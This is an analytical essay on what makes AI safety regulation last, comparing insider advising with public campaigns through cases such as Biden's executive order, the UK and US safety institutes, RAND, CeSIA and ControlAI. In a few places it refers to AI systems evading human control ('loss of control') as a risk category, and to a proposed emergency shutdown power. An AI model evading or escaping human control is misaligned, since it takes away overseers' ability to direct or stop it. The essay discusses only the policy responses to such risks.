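# Insider access and public pressure as sources of lasting AI safety regulation

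## Insider access, public pressure and what makes a rule last

AI safety regulation is law that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the debate since 2023 has concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs through June 2026, covers six bills from American states. All six address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model carries out under minimal human control. They define catastrophe by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In 2024 the European Union enacted a law that covers frontier models, and California and New York followed in 2025. Congress has not passed an equivalent.

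Where no such law applies, the companies mostly police themselves through voluntary commitments, which are promises about their conduct that no law obliges them to make or keep. A binding rule is one that a public authority or a court can enforce with a penalty or an order. People who want binding rules have pursued them in two ways. Some advise officials and legislators in private as technical experts, while others build public pressure through campaigns, protest and elections. Even when a rule is adopted, it may not last. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. The harder question is which route, if either, leads to rules that are still in force, and still enforced, some years later.

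### Two routes to a rule

Insider access is influence that comes from advising officials or legislators directly, usually in private and on technical grounds. For example, a minister's adviser may have to decide this month which questions the government will ask AI companies about their safety practices, without the time or training to work out good ones. An expert outside government sends the adviser a two-page memo of proposed wording. If the adviser trusts the expert, some of the wording goes into the official text, and almost nobody learns how it got there.

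Charbel, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), wrote in a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong that about 70 percent of CeSIA's work is invisible to outsiders and consists of memos and letters to one policymaker at a time. Through this work, CeSIA added questions on whistleblower protection and risk thresholds to the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which companies publicly answer a common list of questions. The memos give officials expertise they lack. They often also point to another official document that already contains the same language, which reassures the minister that adopting it carries no political risk.

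Public pressure is influence that comes from making inaction politically riskier, whether through the media, protest, petitions, constituents or elections. Suppose several hundred constituents telephone a senator's office in the week before a vote on an AI bill. The senator learns nothing about AI from the calls, but now knows that some voters are watching the vote and may remember it, so doing nothing carries a political risk it didn't carry before. Campaigners who work this way are trying to increase the issue's salience, meaning the attention voters and the media give it.

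Political scientists call the two routes inside and outside lobbying. In the encyclopedia entry *Outside Lobbying*, Tresch (2021) sorts outside tactics partly by how much they require of citizens. A press release requires nothing and a petition only a signature, while a strike or demonstration takes time and can lead to confrontation. For groups that already have access, going public can also damage their standing with the officials they advise.

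*Lobbying, inside and out* presents a formal model in which a politician chooses how far a reform should go, one interest group defends the status quo, and another pushes for change. The groups use inside lobbying to influence the content of the proposal and outside lobbying to influence whether it succeeds. Spending on inside lobbying is associated with compromise, which in the model reflects the influence of the group that wanted no reform. This is somewhat worrying for advocates of AI safety, because the companies they want to regulate have experts and access of their own. Some in the industry have also begun to use public pressure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that investors and executives backed a network of super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates), which launched in August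 2025 with more than $100 million.

Insider access and public pressure overlap in practice. ControlAI, a campaign group, has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers, and Charbel calls such briefings "insider-ish" but fairly visible. In private conversations, CeSIA cites a poll in which French respondents favored red lines for AI by nine to one to tell political advisers that a measure is safe to support. An employee who publicly resigns from an AI company and explains why turns inside knowledge into public pressure. Whether an official was moved by learning about the technology or about the voters is therefore a better guide than where the conversation happened.

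### What it takes to undo a rule

Charbel concedes that access to the executive branch "most likely evaporates on election day". But language that an expert helped put into a statute remains there after the expert's allies leave office, while a presidential order can be revoked quickly even if it had mass public support. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, the Congressional Research Service noted of the first Trump transition that how easily a new president can change a policy depends on how the government adopted it.

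The forms below run from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | A decision by its own leadership |
| Executive order (a US president's instruction to federal agencies) | Any later president, alone | A signature |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress with the president | A new round of rulemaking, or an act of Congress, with a fast track for recent rules |
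| State statute | The state's legislature and governor; Congress; the courts | A state bill, a federal law that overrides it, or a ruling |
| Federal statute | Congress and the president; the courts | Majorities in both chambers, in practice 60 of 100 senators, and a signature; or a ruling |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments | A proposal from the European Commission, then the agreement of both bodies |

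A pledge is the least durable kind of rule because the party that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) did so in February 2026, when it replaced the scaling policy it first published in 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company "dropped its pledge to pause development" if its models far outstripped safety research. Anthropic's stated reasons included slow government action and safeguards too demanding for one company to build alone. These reasons may have been good, but Anthropic could make the change without anyone outside the company accepting them.

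Presidents can reverse one another's executive orders for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes one such dispute, over whether federal contractors must tell their employees that the law does not require them to join a union. George H. W. Bush ordered the notices in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Biden's AI order has gone through only one such reversal, when Donald Trump rescinded it.

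Agency rules are harder to repeal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), an agency must generally publish the proposed repeal of a final rule, take public comments, and then issue a new final rule, which in most cases cannot take effect for another 30 days. An agency can skip these steps when it withdraws guidance documents, which explain existing duties without adding new ones.

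Recent rules are particularly vulnerable because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress strike down a new rule by simple majorities within a limited window. The window reopens for rules that an outgoing administration issued in its last months. Congress used the act successfully once in its first twenty years, then a record 22 times in 2025, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Thirteen of the 22 disapprovals followed the usual procedure, and five of those thirteen overturned rules that advocacy groups had gone to court to obtain. The groups had won lawsuits against agencies for missing deadlines, but the agencies then issued the rules inside the window. Those groups arguably ended up worse off than if they had lost, because the act now bars the agencies from issuing "substantially the same" rules without new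 authority. The Biden administration's most important environmental rules escaped because it had finished them early in 2024.

A state statute can be challenged in more ways. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. According to LawFuel, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and on April 24, 2026 the Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a magistrate judge froze enforcement. The legislature voted 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate to replace the law with a narrower one, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. Congress can also override state laws by passing a federal law, which is called preemption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it.

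Whether an EU regulation is more durable than a federal statute is debatable. No single government can revoke an EU regulation, and repeal would need the consent of institutions that seldom agree quickly, but amendment can be fast. The Commission proposed changes to the EU's AI Act in November 2025, and Parliament approved an amended text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, so the whole process took about eight months.

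### Durability, and why strength is a separate matter

A rule is durable if it survives a change of government, withstands organized attempts to repeal or weaken it, and is enforced. It can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

Surviving one election is weak evidence that a law will last. In Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020), the political scientist Eric Patashnik reviewed a study of major repeals by Congress since 1877. In that study, a significant law's risk of repeal rose for about ten years after it passed and then dropped sharply, and laws that one party passed alone were more likely to be repealed, whatever their margin. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024 and the American laws on frontier models are younger still, so all of them have most of those ten years ahead.

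Opponents can organize against a rule without waiting for an election, and they can weaken it without repealing it. Polis was governor throughout the life of Colorado's first AI law. The state replaced that law with another, but EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that the new one exempts many of the businesses likely to use automated decision-making from its requirements and does not let individuals sue under it. The original rule failed this test even though Colorado still has an AI statute. The postponement in Brussels is harder to judge, because a delayed duty may still take effect in full or may be delayed again.

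When judging whether a rule will last, people most often forget to ask whether it will be enforced. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The House passed it by 360 votes to 58 and the Senate by 79 to 18, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously. Yet by mid-2025 President Trump had announced three times that the Justice Department would not enforce it, as Brookings' *The TikTok Ban That Wasn't* recorded. Congress can also stop a rule's enforcement less visibly, by forbidding an agency to spend money on it while the text of the rule stays in effect.

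Careless drafting can do the same damage even when nobody opposes the rule. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job seekers. Nobody could tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the definition, and a missing report may only mean that the employer has nothing to report. The city agency in charge cannot start an investigation on its own, and the researchers knew of no complaints that might have prompted one.

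A rule may also last because it demands very little. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. California's first attempt, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and no later bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the requirement. Legislators in California and New York also removed mandatory outside evaluations from their bills before the governors signed them, though Illinois has since approved a bill that keeps them. The main requirement in the laws that passed is to publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The leading developers were already writing such documents.

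A law's survival is weak evidence of success unless we also know its strength, meaning what it makes companies do that they would not have done anyway. Stronger laws may even be less likely to last, since companies have no reason to attack a rule that places no burden on them.

### Five questions for every case

Comparing a memo in Paris with a statute in Sacramento, or either with the safety rules of an older industry, takes a fixed set of questions:

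1. Who pushed for the rule?
2. By which route did they push, insider access or public pressure?
3. What legal form resulted?
4. Who attacked it?
5. What was in force in December 2026?

The date in the last question matters because laws often take effect long after they pass. In December 2026, for instance, Colorado had repealed its old AI law, but the replacement was not due to take effect until January 1, 2027.

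Whether insider access or public pressure works better is the hardest question to answer, because nearly every case mixes them. Tresch reports that most interest groups combine inside and outside tactics, and De Bruycker and Beyers, in *Lobbying strategies and success*, found neither kind inherently more successful in EU lawmaking. The British campaign against the slave trade, which some AI activists take as their model, had parliamentarians and lawyers among its founders and also won wide popular support. The campaign formed its committee in 1787, and Parliament prohibited the trade in 1807. Because the campaign had both insiders and public support, nobody can isolate which one led Parliament to act.

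Practitioners also have trouble working out what caused events they took part in. When Charbel credited a list of policy outcomes to insiders, a colleague objected that outside pressure may have made it possible for insiders to push at all, and Charbel partly agreed. A commenter who works in French AI policy doubted that CeSIA in particular had contributed much to the outcomes. Charbel measures CeSIA's influence by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects to that measure because officials cite language they already find acceptable, so counting citations cannot show who made it acceptable.

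## What insider access built in Washington and London in 2023

In autumn 2023, the American and British governments both acted on expert advice about AI. On October 30, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI companies to report their largest training runs. Three days later, at a summit in Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Both leaders lost power within fifteen months. The reporting requirement ended with Biden's presidency, but the institute continued under the Labour government that replaced Sunak's.

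### A duty to report the largest training runs

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers report their training activities and plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model.

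The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger because nobody can test a model before it exists. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

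Biden could impose the reporting requirement without Congress because the Defense Production Act, a Cold War–era law, lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can supply the national defense. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the most powerful models and how safe they were. Section 4.2 did not let officials stop a training run or hold back a release.

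Commerce asked its first questions in a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September, it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months.

### RAND, the fellows and the charge of undue influence

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, a Senate subcommittee heard very similar ideas from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that runs four federally funded research centers. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) proposed that the government require reports on large computing clusters, impose security rules on developers of models above 10^26 operations, have those models independently assessed, create a safe channel for sharing safety problems, make sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers, and screen the DNA itself.

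The order used the same 10^26 figure and required reports on clusters. It also addressed DNA screening, mostly through conditions on federal research money. Alstott wanted developers to meet security standards, but the order only required them to describe the security they had. Alstott also wanted independent reviewers to examine a model before and during training and again before release, with the option of holding it back, while the order had companies report on their own tests.

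The resemblance doesn't prove that RAND supplied the wording, since Alstott had recently worked at the White House and the ideas could have traveled in either direction. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, provides more direct evidence by interviewing a Politico colleague, Brendan Bordelon, who had found that RAND staff shaped parts of the order. Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which other RAND employees objected, worried that RAND, after taking money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement that gives great weight to the risk of AI causing human extinction. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

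In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz made a formal accusation based on this reporting in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, above all for section 4. RAND's spokesperson had said RAND gave initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher whom Politico quoted, in remarks that Liberty Nation reprinted, thought even that description was damaging. The researcher argued that helping officials draft their own priorities is technical assistance, but that proposing the key provisions made RAND an "influence operation".

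Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, which overstates it, because the independent assessments are missing.

A parallel dispute concerned people placed inside government. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He tied the fellows to negotiations over AI legislation in Congress, but his evidence about the executive order concerned RAND. Many fellowships ran through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technical specialists and helps place them for a year or two. The argument for such programs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, is that policymakers struggle to keep up with technology.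 Horizon denies pursuing particular policy goals or screening fellows for ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) added details from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. It reported that Matheny, while serving in the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University center that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given the center $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all ethics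 rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that President Trump had used the same hiring law to recruit AI experts.

The critics' case is stronger on process than on substance. Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had a stake in Anthropic, was funding RAND, whose staff helped write rules for Anthropic's industry, and the public learned about it from leaks and records requests. RAND says the money doesn't influence the substance of its recommendations. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because donors can fund people who already agree with them. Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy's money also had a "chilling effect" on Washington policy experts who doubted the extreme risks but didn't want to offend a major funder.

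Cruz claimed that the order would protect established AI companies, but its reporting requirement applied to those companies, since no small start-up was going to train a model with 10^26 operations. Other critics told Bordelon that talk of catastrophe distracted officials from privacy and bias. That may have been true in Congress, but the order had sections on privacy and civil rights.

The controversy also reached the government's testing work. The order had put the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, in charge of testing guidelines. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, House lawmakers warned NIST that "scientific merit and transparency must remain a paramount consideration".

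### What revocation removed and what it left

In October 2024 the White House reported in *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed all of the more than 100 actions due in the order's first year. In April 2024, in a paper that Cruz quoted against them, RAND researchers had warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

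Commerce's reporting rule was still only a proposal. In principle it could have outlived the order, because the department's power to collect the information came from the Defense Production Act and an older delegation, which Trump left in place. But the instruction to use that power came from the order. In November 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) described AI companies' sharing of information with the federal government as voluntary. Finishing the rule in Biden's last months might not have saved it, since Congress could have overturned a rule that late under the Congressional Review Act.

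The people who had worked on the order left too. *Biden's AI Policy Team*, published by Pirate Wires, found that most of the senior figures had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies.

The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up within NIST to test frontier models, fared better. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that CAISI would do much of the same work, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the announcement left out loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. This omission narrowed the focus, because evading human control was one of the three dangers that Biden's order had used to define the models it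 covered. CAISI was still testing models in June 2026, when a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) called it a "trusted resource" for AI companies.

### Britain's institute

Sunak's institute also came from access. The policy analyst Anton Leicht credits it, along with the Bletchley summit, to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. In his account, politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it, so those who did had some freedom to add their own proposals. By 2025 this no longer worked well, because politicians believed they understood AI and an aide could quickly look up which side an expert had taken in the last fight over regulation.

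The institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI that started with £100 million. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, added a team on criminal misuse, and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its budget by then was about £66 million a year. Congress had allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million for 2024.

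Britain's AI Safety Institute had no legal power to make developers hand over their models, so it could test them only if the companies agreed. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a bill. Access to Sunak therefore produced a lasting organization with money and expertise, but no binding rules for companies.

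The British institute had an easier time partly because the parties agreed on it. A Conservative prime minister founded it, and Labour had no reason to treat it as an opponent's project. Leicht writes that AI safety in Washington was associated with Democrats closely enough to "suffer political retaliation", though Democrats did little to defend it. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety."

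Yet CAISI survived in the same hostile Washington, with much less money. Whittlestone offers a likely reason in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Governments that care little about AI safety may still want to know what new models can do, because this helps them with innovation and national security. A new government can repurpose a testing institute by renaming it and shortening its list of risks, which is harder to do with a reporting duty. Companies subject to a reporting duty also have a reason to want it removed.

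Three cases are too few to show that the duty ended the order. The duty existed only in a document that one signature could cancel, while both institutes had employees and budgets. The institutes also asked nothing of companies that the companies had not accepted. Any of these differences could explain the outcome.

### The practitioner's case for working inside

A 2026 essay by Charbel of CeSIA makes the fullest case for this kind of work. Charbel calls the beginner's approach "the bazooka". An advocate who expects only one meeting delivers urgent talking points, whatever the official needs. That can be reasonable in a parliament, where a bad meeting with one member leaves hundreds of others to approach. But in an executive branch, perhaps three or four people matter for AI, and they all know one another.

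Charbel's alternative is to become a "useful assistant". The adviser finds out what an official is working on that month and helps with it, even when it has little to do with catastrophic risk. The adviser might write a short note on a question that puzzles the official, or introduce the official to someone worth knowing. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. By then the two trust each other, and the adviser can speak plainly about the dangers.

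Charbel doesn't claim that this suits every country. Briefing legislators, as ControlAI does, makes sense in Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force the government to act. In France, the president dominates and the main AI legislation has already passed in Brussels. Charbel would still give a third of CeSIA's effort to French legislators if its staff tripled. Even where a law exists, officials decide how strictly to enforce it, and some subjects, such as military AI, lie outside the EU's AI Act.

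The essay also argues for modest requests. Campaigners who hold out for a moratorium on AI development may neglect measures that could pass now, such as transparency or mandatory incident reporting, which would be a "meaningful improvement over literally nothing". The 2023 order partly fits this pattern, since it included the reports RAND requested but not the independent assessments. But the reporting duty, though modest, did not survive the change of president.

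Charbel also worried about this, conceding that relying on a few officials creates a "single point of failure", while legislatures and public pressure are slower but more durable. Biden's order supports this view. The British institute shows that what insiders build can outlast their access if someone turns their advice into an organization before the election. The essay has no good answer for a government that refuses to listen at all. Charbel writes that if the United States is a "hard no through 2028", much of CeSIA's strategy has to wait. A commenter replied that this sounded like a reason to find a more flexible strategy.

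Tom, the commenter from French AI policy who doubted CeSIA's influence, also argued that bad public work attracts criticism, whereas outsiders never see a bad private memo, so nothing forces its author to improve. He added that when only three or four officials matter, one careless organization can spoil their trust in every other group without anyone finding out why. RAND's experience supports his first point. Outside scrutiny of its drafting came after Biden had signed the order, too late to improve the text, and much of it came from people who wanted the order gone.

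Tom also argued that people who want to remain trusted advisers learn not to raise anything unwelcome, so insiders come to act as a brake. Charbel accepts part of this: an adviser who never states the real risks "risk[s] becoming a sycophant". Alstott, a partial counterexample, asked for independent assessments in open testimony while RAND was close to the White House. It is harder to know what RAND's staff advised in private, where the temptation to stay quiet would be strongest. Tom proposes that insiders explain their reasoning openly, so that officials trust them for being right and not for offering political cover. This standard is demanding, but it would make bad advice easier to catch.

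### The Center for AI Policy and the price of lobbying Congress

Laws passed by Congress are much harder to undo than executive action, and the Center for AI Policy tried to get one passed. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, ran briefings on Capitol Hill and drafted its own bill, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to get a license and independent audits. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. The Center shut down in June 2025 because it had run out of money.

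The organization was partly at fault because it hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two members of its founding team early. But it also struggled to find willing funders. Many doubted that advocacy was worth the risk, since a clumsy campaign can make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas a weak research paper usually goes unread. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with extreme risks, supported it, but most of the large grantmakers in the field did not.

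American tax law reinforces this caution. Donations to a group that exists mainly to lobby are not deductible, and many foundations can't give to one at all. Donations for research and education don't face the same obstacle. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift to RAND, to be spent at Matheny's discretion, on top of the $16 million that Cruz counted for 2023. Horizon's fellowships also lasted. A recruitment notice at Rutgers lists placements at the Department of War, a name the Pentagon adopted only in September 2025, so the program was still recruiting then or later.

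So more of the money went to people who advised the government or worked inside it than to people who asked Congress for a law. The center closed the same week the Senate Commerce Committee was rewriting the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

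## Campaigns for a pause or a ban, 2023 to 2026

While the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for a licensing law, other groups campaigned in public for companies to pause work on the most capable AI, or never to build anything much more capable. They began with open letters in 2023. By September 2026, legislators in both the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

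### Three statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company less than four months later.

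The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, asked for much less that May. Its one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing was easy for them because the statement proposed no policy. But it has probably been more useful to campaigners than the pause letter, since they can tell any politician that the people building AI agree about the danger.

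In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another statement, this time without a six-month limit. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 people signed at first, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and the total later passed 100,000. The three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this one.

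### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants an international halt to the development of the most capable models and forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and some of its members have accepted arrest for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Neither group draws large crowds. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, said on a podcast that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A protest in London in February 2026, one of the biggest against AI up to that point, drew a few hundred people.

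In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and found it too easy to ignore. He thought that pressure on a company comes from turning up every day and "actually being annoying". He wanted DeepMind's chief executive to promise to stop releasing frontier models if rivals did the same. The strikers got press coverage, but Google kept releasing models. Even if Trazzi had succeeded, DeepMind could later have withdrawn its pledge.

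Late that year, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly from a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI issued statements condemning violence.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI also wants a ban on superintelligence, but it started with legislators. In late 2024 it had no contacts in Parliament. About three of its staff wrote to members of both houses, explained the risk of extinction to them one at a time, and asked each to sign a public statement. They then encouraged the signatories to raise the subject in debates and amendments.

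The statement is mild and doesn't mention a ban. Members who sign it cite the 2023 warning about extinction, welcome specialized AI for science and medicine, call superintelligence a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to deliver the binding rules it promised. That promise was in Labour's manifesto, so Labour members who signed were asking their own party to keep it.

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that 125 politicians had signed by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who didn't already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5 percent signed. Ordinary supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which produced only about five to ten signatures. By its own count, ControlAI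 has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians. It has also briefed the prime minister's office.

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. Zero Hour, which is campaigning for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. The writers rate the two campaigns' requests as equally demanding, but Zero Hour's was arguably harder to agree to, because its supporters had to endorse a particular bill.

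Some of ControlAI's supporters went further. The Lords then held two debates on superintelligence. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, for instance if they threatened large-scale harm to human life. ControlAI helped draft it. According to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

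In September Sobel introduced a separate bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Signing this letter was much bolder than signing the original statement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and backbench bills introduced this way seldom pass without the government's help.

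Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, normally the first full debate, on November 13. Six days later, Ben Lake, a Welsh MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, was to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so the House had probably not debated Sobel's bill.

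The binding AI bill that Labour promised in 2024 still doesn't exist. Ministers have given different reasons, and at Labour's 2026 party conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train.

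By December the government wanted international agreement first and planned to seek it through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed its own law. He also rejected a legal requirement for independent testing before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials feared that if Britain created a new regulator, the country's testing institute could lose its early access to American models, which the companies provide voluntarily.

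There is limited evidence for this worry. Research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith (2026) cites in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, which might explain some of the four-point difference. A British law could have a larger effect, since companies would lose less by withholding models from a smaller market.

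ControlAI also mostly briefed backbenchers, while the companies talked to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so this doesn't prove undue influence, but it does mean that ministers heard about the costs of regulation far more often than they heard from ControlAI.

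### Whether to build a mass movement

Some campaigners think that politicians will keep refusing until many more voters care. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, argued in a 2025 report that most advocacy on AI had been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It thought social movements suited a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, because they can take up several harms at once, including new ones as they emerge.

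Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that the climate movement benefited from its variety. Some groups changed how people thought about the problem, while others bought shares in energy companies or worked to elect green candidates. They could disagree about nearly everything else because they all wanted to stop global warming. People angry about AI, such as Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data center and researchers worried about extinction, have no such common goal, and Rogers isn't sure they could ever settle on one demand.

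Felix de Simone, organizing director of PauseAI US, said that a pause is already popular with Americans and that the group's job is to channel that support "into action". He began in environmental policy and concluded from it that campaigners shouldn't trust an industry or let it set the narrative. He thinks some people in AI safety still divide AI companies into good and bad ones, even though all of them are in the same race.

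The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 against building a movement because he expected people with simpler messages to capture it. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, had a similar fear and cited data centers' water use, where AI safety researchers and other critics of AI dispute the facts. PauseAI's answer is to welcome anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. That protects PauseAI's own message, but PauseAI can't control what a wider movement asks for.

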